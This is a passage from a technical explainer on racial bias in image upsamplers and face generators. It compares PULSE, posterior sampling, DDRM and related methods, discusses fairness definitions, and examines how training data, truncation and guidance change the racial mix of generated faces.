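Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = Pr(x ∈ cᵢ | y)

People with B-like inputs must then get B faces a third of the time, because a third of them belong to B. An upsampler that always returns the same face for the same input cannot do this, so a method that is fair in this sense must involve chance. The condition is also hard to check, because an auditor would need to know the true probability of each group for every blurred input.

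Symmetric pairwise error requires the errors between any two groups to cancel out:

Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x ∈ cⱼ) = Pr(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x ∈ cᵢ)

Conditional proportional representation guarantees symmetric errors between any two groups. For example, the number of Black people reconstructed as white would equal the number of white people reconstructed as Black. Among the 540 people with B-like inputs, two thirds belong to A and a third of the reconstructed faces are B, so 540 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 120 members of A get B faces. The number of B members who get A faces is 540 × 1/3 × 2/3, which is also 120. The A-like inputs add 80 errors in each direction, which gives the 200 in the table. When everyone belongs to exactly one group, symmetric errors in turn guarantee proportional representation, since every group gains as many faces as it loses.

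### What no algorithm can achieve

Racial categories have no natural boundaries, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether East and South Asians count as one group or two. Jalal and colleagues therefore ask which kinds of fairness an algorithm can satisfy for every possible grouping at once, without being told the groups. They call an algorithm that does this obliviously fair.

Posterior sampling is the only algorithm that obliviously satisfies conditional proportional representation, meaning that it does so however people are divided into groups. If the only groups are A and B, other algorithms can satisfy it too, such as one that returns A and B in the right proportions but uses the same A face every time. That algorithm would fail if A were divided into younger and older people, because one of the two would never appear. Each further division adds another requirement, and a method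 that meets all of them must draw every kind of face with its probability given the input, which is what posterior sampling does.

Parity fails the same test. Suppose group A consists of two subgroups, and a method reconstructs 60% of the faces from each subgroup and from group B as members of their own group. If it reconstructs another 10% of each subgroup's faces as members of the other subgroup, those still count as correct for A as a whole. A's rate is then 70% and B's is 60%, so the method satisfies parity across the two subgroups and B, but not between A and B. It can satisfy both only if it never confuses the subgroups.

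Jalal and colleagues extend the argument to prove that parity holds for every grouping only if reconstruction is perfect. Most of those groupings consist of arbitrary sets of faces that nobody would want to protect, so the general theorem is a weaker objection to parity than it sounds. The version with one subdivision matters more in practice, because auditors disagree about whether to divide Asians into smaller groups.

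Parity also conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group has more than half the people and the blur can confuse it with others. In the example, parity means both groups have the same error rate e, so A loses 1,080e members to B and gains 270e. Proportional representation requires the loss and the gain to be equal, which is possible only if e is zero. When the error rates in the table are equal, A loses 480 members and gains only 120, so 47% of the faces are B.

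Jalal and colleagues prove that, for any division of people into separate groups, the prior can still be reweighted so that posterior sampling has equal error rates across the groups. With two groups, each gets a weight of one half. But engineers then have to choose the groups and label the training data, neither of which posterior sampling otherwise requires.

### A test with cats and dogs

Jalal and colleagues tested the theory on photographs of animals, whose species a classifier can identify more easily than a person's race. They trained a StyleGAN2 generator on a set of images that was 20% cats and 80% dogs, and used it for both PULSE and posterior sampling. The test photographs, 125 cats and 500 dogs, had the same mix. The table shows how many animals each method reconstructed as the wrong species.

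| Input size in pixels | PULSE: cats | PULSE: dogs | Posterior sampling: cats | Posterior sampling: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 2 × 2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 4 × 4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 8 × 8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |

A single pixel carries almost no information about species, so posterior sampling should return cats about 20% of the time whatever the input. It would then get 100 cats and 100 dogs wrong on average, close to the actual 102 and 106. With 8 × 8 inputs, PULSE turned 81% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. Cats made up 5% of its output, compared with 18% for posterior sampling. PULSE made fewer errors in total, 111 against 129, as expected of a method that favours the majority.

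When PULSE used a generator trained on 80% cats and was tested on images in the same proportion, it got 123 of 125 dogs wrong but only one of 500 cats. With a generator trained on balanced data, it got 160 of 500 cats and 179 of 500 dogs wrong at the same resolution. Balancing the training data removed the strong bias toward cats, though at 1 × 1 resolution PULSE still turned many more cats into dogs than dogs into cats.

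Another test in the paper's appendix separates the effect of the search from that of the generator more clearly. Jalal and colleagues had the generator trained on 20% cats produce 200 pictures, 60 of cats and 140 of dogs, then shrank them and asked each method to reconstruct them. With 8 × 8 inputs, PULSE got 48 cats and four dogs wrong, while posterior sampling got 11 cats and 14 dogs wrong. The generator had made all of these cats, so PULSE's errors can't be explained by the generator being unable to make them. This is good evidence that a reconstruction method can produce a larger imbalance than the generator has.

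Comparing posterior sampling with PULSE does not show which feature of posterior sampling caused the difference in their results. It added noise at every step, ran for 1,500 steps and searched over all of StyleGAN2's random inputs, while PULSE searched over only some of them. Changing one feature at a time would show whether the noise made the difference, as the theory suggests.

### Does the theory explain the white Obama?

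The two-group argument applies to methods that maximise accuracy. PULSE doesn't quite do this, because it accepts any matching face its search finds. If it always chose the more likely species, it would have got all 125 cats and no dogs wrong from single-pixel inputs, but it got 113 cats and 58 dogs wrong. Jalal and colleagues show that at higher resolutions PULSE behaves much like a method that chooses the majority group, but they don't derive this from how it searches.

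Even a method that returns the single most likely face might not return a face from the most likely group. Suppose group B's faces are much more alike than group A's. Each typical B face could then be more probable than any particular A face, although most people belong to A. The theory predicts what happens to groups only if the method effectively adds up the probability of all the faces in each group.

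Menon and colleagues tested their model, PULSE, on photographs from FairFace and found a matching face for 79% of the Black people and 83% of the white people. These rates don't measure whether PULSE preserved a person's race, because a white face that matched a Black person's blurred photograph counted as a success.

Jalal and colleagues used both PULSE and posterior sampling to reconstruct images of Obama and four people from the FFHQ dataset, and posterior sampling preserved their features better. But they used StyleGAN2 for PULSE and a different generative model, NCSNv2, for posterior sampling. The improvement could come from the model, the reconstruction method or both, so the face results are weaker evidence than the animal results.

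They also gave no error rates by race. They used CLIP to label age and glasses in 500 FFHQ faces, and reported error counts only for posterior sampling. The errors were nearly symmetric. Ten adults without glasses came out as children without glasses, and ten children without glasses came out as adults without glasses. Laszkiewicz and colleagues later tested posterior sampling on faces with race labels.

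### When the prior does not match the users

Posterior sampling keeps groups in proportion only if the model's prior matches the mix of people who use it. If the model in the example keeps its 80/20 prior but half of the 1,350 users belong to B, the error rates stay at 5/27 for A and 20/27 for B, so 125 members of A get B faces and 500 members of B get A faces. B then makes up half of the users but only 22% of the output. Jalal and colleagues matched their test animals to the training mix, so their main test could not reveal this problem.

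*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) gives a limit on the error caused by a wrong prior. If the model's prior differs from the true one by at most ε, the probabilities it assigns after seeing the input differ from the true ones by at most 2κε, where κ depends on the true prior and on how the blurring works. A small mismatch can therefore still matter if κ is large. Both differences are total variation distances, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same set of faces.

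Reconstruction is worse for a group that is missing from the prior altogether. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts* (2024) removed every 4 from the data used to train a prior. The model then tended to reconstruct blurred 4s as 9s. Drawing more posterior samples cannot fix this, because posterior sampling only produces images that have nonzero probability under the prior.

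Clearer inputs can compensate for a poor prior in some settings. *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors* (2021) shows that a model trained on brain scans can recover abdominal scans with a modest number of extra measurements, even if it assigns those scans extremely low probability. But the proof requires each measurement to be a random mixture of the whole image. Pixelation averages neighbouring pixels, so the result gives no guarantee for pixelated faces.

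### Sampling in practice

Exact posterior sampling can also be impractically slow. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that in some cases no algorithm can do it in reasonable time, even though the model can generate images quickly when it has no input to match. The proof uses a basic assumption of cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are worst cases, and blurred faces may be easier, but the theorems do not guarantee that the approximations used in practice are fair.

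Diffusion Posterior Sampling, a popular approximation to posterior sampling, may not produce true posterior samples. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it to upsample photographs eightfold, drawing 50 reconstructions from the same input. The reconstructions varied much less than those from a diffusion model trained for upsampling. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method comes closer to finding the single most probable image. Weakening the term that ties the image to the input brought some of the method's statistics nearer to those of a true sampler, but ruined the images. They did not measure race, but a method that behaves this way could bring back the bias toward majority faces that posterior sampling is supposed to remove.

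*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested several such approximations on small mathematical problems with known answers. Even when the prior was exactly right, some gave the wrong relative weight to different kinds of answer, and some returned answers that were common in the prior but did not fit the input. A company therefore can't assume that its upsampler is proportional because the method has "posterior sampling" in its name. It would have to count the results to find out.

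### Equal numbers of errors, unequal risks

Even with exact posterior sampling, a member of B has a 74% chance of getting an A face, while a member of A has a 19% chance of getting a B face. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that with two groups, the minority will always have the higher error rate. The gap was large in their FFHQ results, where five of the ten children with glasses were reconstructed in another category, compared with 19 of the 301 adults without glasses.

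They defend proportional representation as a way of treating individuals equally, but recognise that it conflicts with the view that historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention. Choosing between these views is a moral question, and the theorems only show how each choice affects the errors. In the example, when B's error rate falls from 20/27 to 4/9, 80 fewer members of B get the wrong face, but 280 more members of A do.

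Jalal and colleagues also point out that a dissatisfied user can run the sampler again. On average, a member of B would need three attempts to get a B face from a B-like input and nine from an A-like input. Rerunning it helps people restoring their own photographs, but not someone who has never seen the person in the picture.

All four definitions depend only on which group a face belongs to, not on how good it looks. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that turns every blurred dog into the same dog but produces varied, realistic cats. If the species can always be identified from the blurred image, the algorithm satisfies parity and conditional proportional representation for cats and dogs, yet it is useless for dogs. This objection does not apply to exact posterior sampling, because it is proportional for every grouping,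 including breeds of dog, but it does apply to an audit that checks only a few broad racial categories.

Ohayon and colleagues instead measure, for each group, the distance between the distribution of its real photographs and that of its reconstructions. They call an algorithm fair if this distance is the same for all groups. The measure accounts for quality and variety, but the conflict over majorities remains. They prove that if an algorithm's overall output has the same distribution as real photographs and one group makes up more than half the people, the distances can be equal only if they are all zero. In the two-group example, posterior sampling gives total variation distances of 5/27 for A and 20/27 for B, the same as the error rates.

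Their measure found a disparity that parity missed. They made synthetic photographs of old and young people, Asian and non-Asian, and tested several upsamplers on them. At 32-fold enlargement, the methods almost never reconstructed old people of either ethnicity as members of their own group. Both success rates were close to zero, so by parity the two groups seemed similarly treated, but the distances showed that the old Asian faces were reconstructed worse.

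## Face generators retrained on controlled racial mixes

Jalal and colleagues' theory assumes that a generator has learned the racial mix of its training photographs exactly, but real generators may not do so. Researchers can test this directly by training the same model on several collections of photographs whose racial mix they control, then counting the faces of each race it produces.

Maluleke and colleagues ran this test with StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small training sets. They drew three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, each with different shares of Black and white people, and trained a separate generator on each. Annotators then labelled 1,000 faces from each generator and another 1,000 from a generator trained on FFHQ. The table leaves out faces that annotators could not classify or labelled as neither Black nor white.

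| Training set | Black share of the photographs | Black share of the generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, mostly white | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace, even | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, mostly Black | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

Every training share lies within the margin of error of the generated share. The two generators trained on uneven FairFace mixes produced faces slightly closer to balance than their training photographs, which is the opposite of amplification. For this GAN, then, LeCun was right that the photographs determine the racial mix, and the results do not support the mode-collapse explanation.

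The evidence is weakest for FFHQ, because Black people make up only about 4% of all its faces. That share and the share in the generator's output both come from samples of 1,000 images, so the margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 percentage points. A generator that produced Black faces at only three-fifths of FFHQ's rate would have had roughly an even chance of passing the test.

The excluded faces could also have skewed the count. The FairFace generators were trained only on photographs labelled Black or white, but annotators put about 18% of the generated faces in neither group and could not place another 15%. If annotators had been unable to place Black faces more often than white ones, the count would have understated the Black share for all three generators. There is no sign of this, because the measured shares are slightly high for two and slightly low for the third.

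### Truncation

Many demos and applications apply truncation instead of using a generator's raw output. In StyleGAN, truncation takes w, the second list of numbers that the network computes from its random input, and moves it toward its average, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.5 every face moves halfway to the average, and at ψ = 0 the generator makes the same face every time.

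A rough calculation shows why truncation shrinks a small group's share so much. Suppose that whether a face looks Black depends on a single number that follows a bell curve, and that 4% of faces lie beyond the cut-off, which is then 1.75 standard deviations from the average. When truncation halves every face's distance from the average (ψ = 0.5), a face has to start 3.5 standard deviations out to stay beyond the cut-off, and only about one in 4,300 does. At ψ = 0.75, about 1% of faces would still look Black. No single number separates racial groups in a real generator, but truncation has the same effect on any group far from the average.

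Black faces were 4% of the FFHQ generator's output without truncation, and at ψ = 0.5 the annotators found none. Maluleke and colleagues then ran their classifier on 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation settings. When the training set was mostly Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces. They call this a symmetric bias, because it favours whichever group is in the majority. They recommend balanced training data as a partial remedy. It can only be partial because, at full truncation, even a generator trained on balanced data produces only one face.

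The photographs and the trained network stayed the same, so the setting alone removed the Black faces. This is some of the clearest causal evidence in the dispute. When annotators compared pairs of faces from the FFHQ generator, they judged the one made at ψ = 0.5 more realistic than the untruncated one 58.7% of the time. Developers who tune the setting for realism by eye will therefore tend to make the output whiter without intending to.

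### Which faces look real

A generator could produce the right number of minority faces but draw them badly. To check for this, Maluleke and colleagues showed annotators pairs of pictures and asked which was more likely to be fake. They used 54,000 comparisons to rank 3,000 faces from the three FairFace generators.

The most realistic faces of each group tended to come from generators trained on many faces from that group. Of the 25 best white faces, 18 came from the mostly white generator and none from the mostly Black one, which would have supplied about three if all the generators produced equally realistic white faces. Of the 25 best Black faces, 19 came from the mostly Black generator, compared with 13 expected under equal quality. This advantage almost disappeared among the top 500 faces of each group, where the mostly Black generator supplied 68 of the white faces, compared with 67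 expected. When a group was in the minority in the training data, the generator seems to have produced fewer highly convincing faces of that group, with little effect on the quality of the rest.

White faces also ranked higher than Black ones overall, making up 48% of the top quarter of the ranking, compared with 26% for Black faces. The annotators had a similar preference when no generator was involved. In 1,700 comparisons of real photographs, they picked the white face as more realistic 55.2% of the time, give or take 2.3 points, so the ranking doesn't by itself show that the generators draw white people better. Maluleke and colleagues could not explain the preference. The photographs of Black people may have been worse, perhaps because of the cameras, or the annotators, whose race the researchers did not record, may have been better at judging faces of their own race.

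In the paper's supplement, when a white face and a Black face from the same generator were compared, the white face was preferred about 60% of the time if the generator was trained on mostly white or balanced data, and 55% if it was trained on mostly Black faces. The rate for real photographs was also about 55%. So roughly half of the preference beyond an even split appears without any generator, and the rest seems to depend on the training mix.

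A developer who relied on automatic scores would have missed all this. The usual score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares features of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The three generators scored almost the same, at 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68.

### Engineering professors

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, reached the opposite conclusion about amplification. They trained two GANs on 17,245 headshots of engineering professors from American university websites. DCGAN is an early, simple design that runs on modest hardware, and ProGAN is a later one with a reputation for resisting mode collapse. Annotators labeled the skin in each picture white or non-white. Non-white faces fell from 24% of the photographs to 11.33% of ProGAN's output and 1.33% of DCGAN's.

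These percentages come from very few pictures. Annotators saw 150 faces from each GAN, so DCGAN's 1.33% is two faces and ProGAN's 11.33% is 17. The 24% for the training data appears to rest on only 50 photographs, so the true share could be between about 12% and 36%. DCGAN's drop is far too large to be due to chance. ProGAN's is less certain, because if the true share were near 12%, ProGAN would have almost matched its training data. With these sample sizes, the test that Jain and colleagues used gives a p-value of about 0.014 for ProGAN, which is weaker evidence than the 0.001 they report.

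The comparison between the two GANs is more informative because both were trained on the same photographs for the same number of passes. ProGAN still generated non-white faces more than eight times as often as the other GAN, a difference that the proportions in the data can't explain.

A larger test on gender also found that the generator's design matters. Microsoft's face-analysis software classed 16.5% of 5,000 photographs as women, compared with 14.8% of ProGAN's faces, 11.8% of DCGAN's and 3.9% of AdaGAN's. AdaGAN had the lowest share even though its makers designed it to reduce mode collapse, but its pictures were so poor that the software could not classify 11.8% of them.

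### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Maluleke and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 12,000 per FairFace set, 128 × 128 pixels | 17,245, 64 × 64 pixels |
| Type of GAN | StyleGAN2-ADA | DCGAN and ProGAN |
| Passes through the photographs | About 2,080 | 50 |
| Labels | Black, white, neither, cannot determine | White skin, non-white skin, can't tell |
| Generated faces labelled | 1,000 per generator | 150 per type of GAN |

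Length of training may explain why the two experiments got different results. Maluleke and colleagues showed each generator 25 million images, counting repeats, while Jain and colleagues showed theirs fewer than 900,000. Hooker's point that networks learn rare features late came from work on classifiers, but if it holds for GANs, the 50 passes in Jain and colleagues' experiment may have been too few for the rarer faces. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because the experiment that found amplification had more photographs.

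The minority groups also differ. In FairFace's uneven sets, the minority was a single racial category with 2,400 photographs. The "non-white" professors presumably included people of East Asian, Indian, African and other descent, each group making up much less than 24% of the professors. A GAN might learn to generate faces from one large minority but not from several small ones.

Measurement probably contributed too. Jain and colleagues classified each face by majority vote, and the number of DCGAN faces counted as non-white dropped when they required more votes. The annotators agreed about white faces but were unsure about the others. Some of the missing non-white faces may therefore have been in the output but drawn too badly for most people to recognise, which would still be a failure of the model.

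Most likely, a simple or briefly trained GAN amplifies the racial imbalance in its training data, while a recent, thoroughly trained one roughly reproduces it. To confirm this, someone would have to train DCGAN on the FairFace sets for 2,000 passes and StyleGAN2-ADA on the professor photos for 50.

### Lightened celebrities and a Snapchat lens

Jain and colleagues also tested CycleGAN, which alters existing photographs instead of generating new faces. It learns to make pictures from one collection resemble those in another. They trained it to make celebrities from the CelebA dataset look like engineering professors. The model added glasses and smiles, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine.

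They attribute this to the white, male majority among the professors. That explanation is doubtful for skin colour. Annotators judged about a quarter of the professors to be non-white, while the high-quality version of CelebA that PULSE's developers used is almost 90% white, so the professors may well have been less white than the celebrities. Faculty portraits might instead have brighter lighting, which would lighten everyone. The paper cannot rule out lighting as the cause because it illustrates the effect with selected pictures of women and non-white people and gives no measurements for white celebrities.

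As a commercial example, they tested Snapchat's "My Twin" lens, which changes the apparent gender of a face. They applied its female version to women, whose faces it should ideally leave unchanged. For six women of colour and six white women, they averaged the colour of a strip across the cheeks and nose before and after, and matched each average to the nearest shade on a chart from the cosmetics company L'Oréal. Five of the women of colour came out one shade lighter and one did not change. Of the white women, two came out lighter, two darker and two unchanged.

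If the lens treated both groups alike, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. The test also can't identify a cause, because Jain and colleagues relied on press and online reports that the lens used a GAN and knew nothing about its training data. They call the result initial support and ask for more rigorous studies, which is fair given that the test used only twelve faces.

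### Do diffusion models amplify more than GANs?

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained a diffusion model on FairFace's 28,760 Black and white faces. White people made up 57% of the photographs and 66% of the generated faces, so the Black share was about a fifth smaller in the output. They generated as many faces as there were photographs, which makes sampling error negligible, and the classifier they used to label faces by race was 97% accurate on real faces.

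They also trained both kinds of model on evenly split sets of 300 to 10,000 photographs. StyleGAN2-ADA's output stayed close to an even split at every size, in line with Maluleke's result. The diffusion models overrepresented white faces, most strongly with 5,000 and 10,000 photographs. Unequal numbers of photographs cannot explain this, since the training sets were balanced.

The experiment is not enough to conclude that diffusion models in general favour white faces. Trained on 10,000 photographs, the diffusion model had an FID of 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with 18 and 17 for the GAN. Scores that high mean that the output still differed greatly from the training photographs, so the experiment may mostly show what happens when a diffusion model learns badly. Perera and Patel also found that models trained on small sets copied some photographs more often than others,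 which can skew the output by itself.

A later comparison, *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), favoured diffusion models over a GAN. The researchers trained diffusion models of several sizes and a GAN called BigGAN, all unconditional (they take no prompt), on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 features. They then generated 10,000 faces from each model and used the same classifier to measure how often each feature appeared in the generated faces and in real photographs held back from training.

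The share of faces with each feature differed only slightly, on average, between the large diffusion model's output and the photographs. The difference was 0.71 percentage points for one group of features, which includes eyeglasses, baldness and the label "male", and 3.25 points for a second group, which includes "young", "smiling" and "big nose". BigGAN's shifts were considerably larger, although its overall image quality was about the same. A smaller diffusion model did no better than BigGAN.

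Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups of features to the classifier, which gives each face a score and applies a cut-off. If a generator shifts all the scores slightly, the share of faces that crosses the cut-off is roughly the size of the shift times the density of faces there. A shift of 0.3 changes the share by 3 points where the density is 0.1, but by only 0.3 points where it is 0.01. Few faces are borderline for eyeglasses, but many are for youth or smiling. Similarly, a generator that made every face slightly paler could push borderline people into another racial category without changing how the clear cases are classified.

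CelebA has no labels for race. The nearest feature is "pale skin", which was among the features with small shifts, but we can't tell from the number of very pale people how many Black people the model produced. The averages could also hide a serious loss for a small group. A drop of 0.71 percentage points hardly matters for a feature that half the faces share, but it would remove more than a sixth of a group that makes up 4% of them.

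One comparison favours a GAN and the other favours diffusion, but they used different GANs, measured different features and trained their diffusion models to very different standards. A model's family seems to matter less than how well the model has learned. Only Perera and Patel's comparison measured race.

### Guidance

Maluleke and colleagues wondered whether guidance does to diffusion models what truncation does to GANs. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left guidance out, because they expected it to affect bias. The common form, classifier-free guidance, combines the network's predictions with and without the prompt like this:

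guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + w × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the network's estimate of the noise to remove, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Higher values of w exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sets out an idealised model in which guidance draws each image x with a probability proportional to p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w. Here p(x) is how common the image is without a prompt, and p(prompt | x) is how well it fits the prompt. The effect of small differences in fit grows quickly as w rises.

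The table shows the share of white faces that a hypothetical model would generate for two invented prompts. The example assumes that the model generates 60% white and 40% Black faces without a prompt, and that all faces within a group fit the prompt equally well.

| Guidance scale | White faces fit twice as well | Black faces fit 1.2 times as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 56% |
| 3 | 92% | 46% |
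| 7 | 99.5% | 30% |

With the second prompt, white faces start as the majority and end as the minority. Unlike truncation, which favours the majority, guidance favours the group that the model associates most strongly with the prompt, even when that group is not the majority.

Much of the literature assumes that generators overrepresent whatever is most common in their training data. Um and Ye (2024), in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, say that guidance makes models concentrate on the densest regions of their data at the expense of "minority" images, meaning unusual images of any kind. An experiment on gender fits this view. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a diffusion model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The model's output followed this pattern less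 closely than the training data did when guidance was weak and there were few noise-removal steps, and more closely when guidance was strong.

The number of steps also affects the output. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps. Whether a diffusion model amplifies imbalances in its data can therefore depend on settings that most papers treat as technical details.

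The most direct test on race comes from *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate faces of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales from 1.5 to 7.5, and classified them as white, Black, Asian or Indian. Between the two most different scales for each occupation, the racial mix changed by 20.2 points on average, so about a fifth of the faces would have to switch category to turn one mix into the other. Some of this change is noise. Each of the three runs produced 100 faces per occupation at each scale, so two batches at the same scale would also differ by several points, and picking the largest difference among five scales inflates the figure further.

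As guidance increased, the direction of change varied by occupation. For authors, the largest group grew at the expense of a smaller one. For singers and scientists, the reverse happened, and for photographers, two groups grew at once. Stronger guidance therefore changes the racial mix without always narrowing it, as the second column of invented figures would predict.

Kim and colleagues checked the mechanism on coloured digits, where they controlled the data. They used an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the diffusion model. When they swapped in a classifier trained on the opposite colours, the same diffusion model drifted the opposite way. In another test on the digits, with classifier-free guidance, about two thirds of the drift occurred between the two lowest guidance scales, so an audit that compares only moderate and strong guidance could miss most of the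 effect.

To offset the drift, the paper's remedy adjusts the prediction the model makes without a prompt. It modestly reduced the average change on race, from 20.2 points to 16.0.

Kim and colleagues changed only the guidance scale in their race test, so the test shows that this setting can alter the racial mix of the output without any change to the trained model. It can't show whether the output is more or less white than the training data, because the developer of Stable Diffusion 3 has not published that data. Maluleke and colleagues trained generators on known racial mixes and then varied truncation, but nobody in this literature has yet done the same with a diffusion model and its guidance scale.

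## Upsamplers and image compressors retrained on balanced and skewed data

Maluleke and colleagues changed the training photographs but kept the same type of generator. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also varied the method, and they studied upsamplers, the kind of model that rendered Obama as a white man. They trained each of five upsamplers twice, once on a racially balanced set of faces and once on a mostly white one, then gave all ten versions the same blurred photographs.

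The balanced set was the training portion of FairFace, about 87,000 photographs. The skewed set, called UnfairFace, was about 20,000 of those photographs, drawn in the racial proportions of CelebA. More than 80% of the faces in UnfairFace are white, and only 0.05%, or about ten, are Southeast Asian.

The five methods were:

- PULSE, which searches a finished GAN's faces for a match.
- pSp (short for Pixel2Style2Pixel), which uses the same GAN without a search. A second network, the encoder, converts the blurred picture directly into the list of numbers that the GAN needs, so the same input always gives the same face.
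- fair-pSp, which is pSp with a different training routine. Tanjim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Image-to-Image Translation Models*, designed the routine because models of this kind left out eyeglasses even when the input clearly showed them. It shows the network rare groups more often, trains it to represent different groups differently, and penalises faces that a classifier puts in the wrong group.
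- Posterior sampling, the random draw that Jalal and colleagues recommend.
- DDRM (Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models), which also tries to sample from the posterior but takes a shortcut. It treats the information that survives shrinking separately from the information that shrinking destroys, and needs only about 20 steps.

The test set had 1,400 other FairFace photographs, 200 from each of the dataset's seven race categories. Laszkiewicz and colleagues shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, had each upsampler enlarge them to 128 by 128, and used the FairFace classifier to label the results.

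### What the scores mean

Each category supplies a seventh of the test faces, so under proportional representation each should also make up a seventh of the reconstructions, about 14%. The chi-squared discrepancy measures how far the output is from equal shares:

discrepancy = 7 × Σ (category's share − 1/7)²

The measure is 0 when all seven categories have equal shares of the faces and 6 when every face falls into one category. If one category had 40% of the faces and the other six had 10% each, it would be 0.54.

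| Method | Race changed, skewed training | Race changed, balanced training | Discrepancy, skewed training | Discrepancy, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 1.49 | 0.04 |

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also report the largest gap between any racial category's share of the output and an equal share of one seventh. For DDRM trained on UnfairFace, the gap was 41 points, so one category, evidently white, made up about 55% of the output. The published averages imply that this version of DDRM preserved the race of about 92% of the white people and only about 22% of everyone else. After balanced training, no category was more than six points from one seventh.

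### Why the blame has no fixed split

DDRM was the least proportional of the five methods on skewed data and the most proportional on balanced data. Posterior sampling did well on both. Suppose a company uses DDRM trained on skewed data and moves to posterior sampling trained on balanced data. Its discrepancy falls from 1.49 to 0.07, a drop of 1.42. How much of the drop comes from the data depends on what the company changes first:

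| Order of changes | Effect of the new data | Effect of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then method | −1.45 | +0.03 |
| Method first, then data | −0.04 | −1.38 |

The data accounts for all of the effect in the first order, and the method accounts for nearly all of it in the second, even though both calculations use the same four measurements. Because the two causes interact, there is no single percentage of the bias that comes from the data here.

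LeCun's claim that the bias comes from the data fits the DDRM results well, since retraining it on new photographs nearly removed the bias. Hooker replied that design choices determine how much harm skewed data does, which fits the comparison between DDRM and posterior sampling on UnfairFace. That comparison extends her point from classifiers to models that generate faces.

Balancing PULSE's training data cut the discrepancy by three quarters, but the share of people whose race changed fell only from 65% to 59%. The balanced version made almost as many errors but spread them over more categories. If PULSE's generator had been trained on balanced photographs in 2020, PULSE would have been less likely to reconstruct the pixelated Obama as white, but it might well still have changed his race.

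PULSE and pSp use the same trained GAN, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reconstruction method better than comparing DDRM with posterior sampling. When the GAN was trained on balanced data, PULSE changed the race of 59% of the people and pSp changed the race of 37%. The difference must come from how each method gets from the blurred input to a face.

DDRM and posterior sampling, by contrast, differ in more than their sampling procedure. Each uses its own diffusion-type network, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues trained DDRM's for 500,000 steps and posterior sampling's for 150,000. The two-by-two comparison therefore shows that the choice of method matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

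Fair-pSp comes close to LeCun's preferred remedy of equalising the categories during training. When trained on UnfairFace, it had a discrepancy of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for ordinary pSp. Training ordinary pSp on FairFace instead reduced the discrepancy to 0.13. Repeating the same ten Southeast Asian photographs cannot supply the variety of thousands. Fair-pSp's gain may also be partly an artefact, because its training penalises faces that a race classifier labels wrongly, and the benchmark also scores faces with a race classifier. Laszkiewicz and colleagues had to write their own version of fair-pSp because no official code existed, and they dropped one component that worked badly with seven categories.

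### A puzzle about posterior sampling

Posterior sampling did surprisingly well on UnfairFace, because even exact sampling should return too many white faces when white faces are much more common in the prior than in the photographs. Six in seven of the test faces were not white, yet each category's share of the output was within ten percentage points of one seventh.

One possible explanation is that 16 by 16 pixels carry enough information about race to outweigh the prior. But DDRM received the same inputs and failed badly, so DDRM and posterior sampling cannot both have sampled from the true posterior. Alternatively, posterior sampling may have followed the input more closely than an exact sampler would, or its network may have learned the skewed proportions poorly.

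Another test in the benchmark used much less detailed inputs. Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the test photographs of each race, shrank the seven averages to 4 by 4 pixels, and had each method reconstruct each one 100 times. Going by the largest gaps they report, PULSE returned about 97% white faces when trained on UnfairFace, DDRM about 94% and posterior sampling about 71%. With inputs this vague, posterior sampling's prior did visibly affect the race of the faces it produced.

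### What balanced data did not fix

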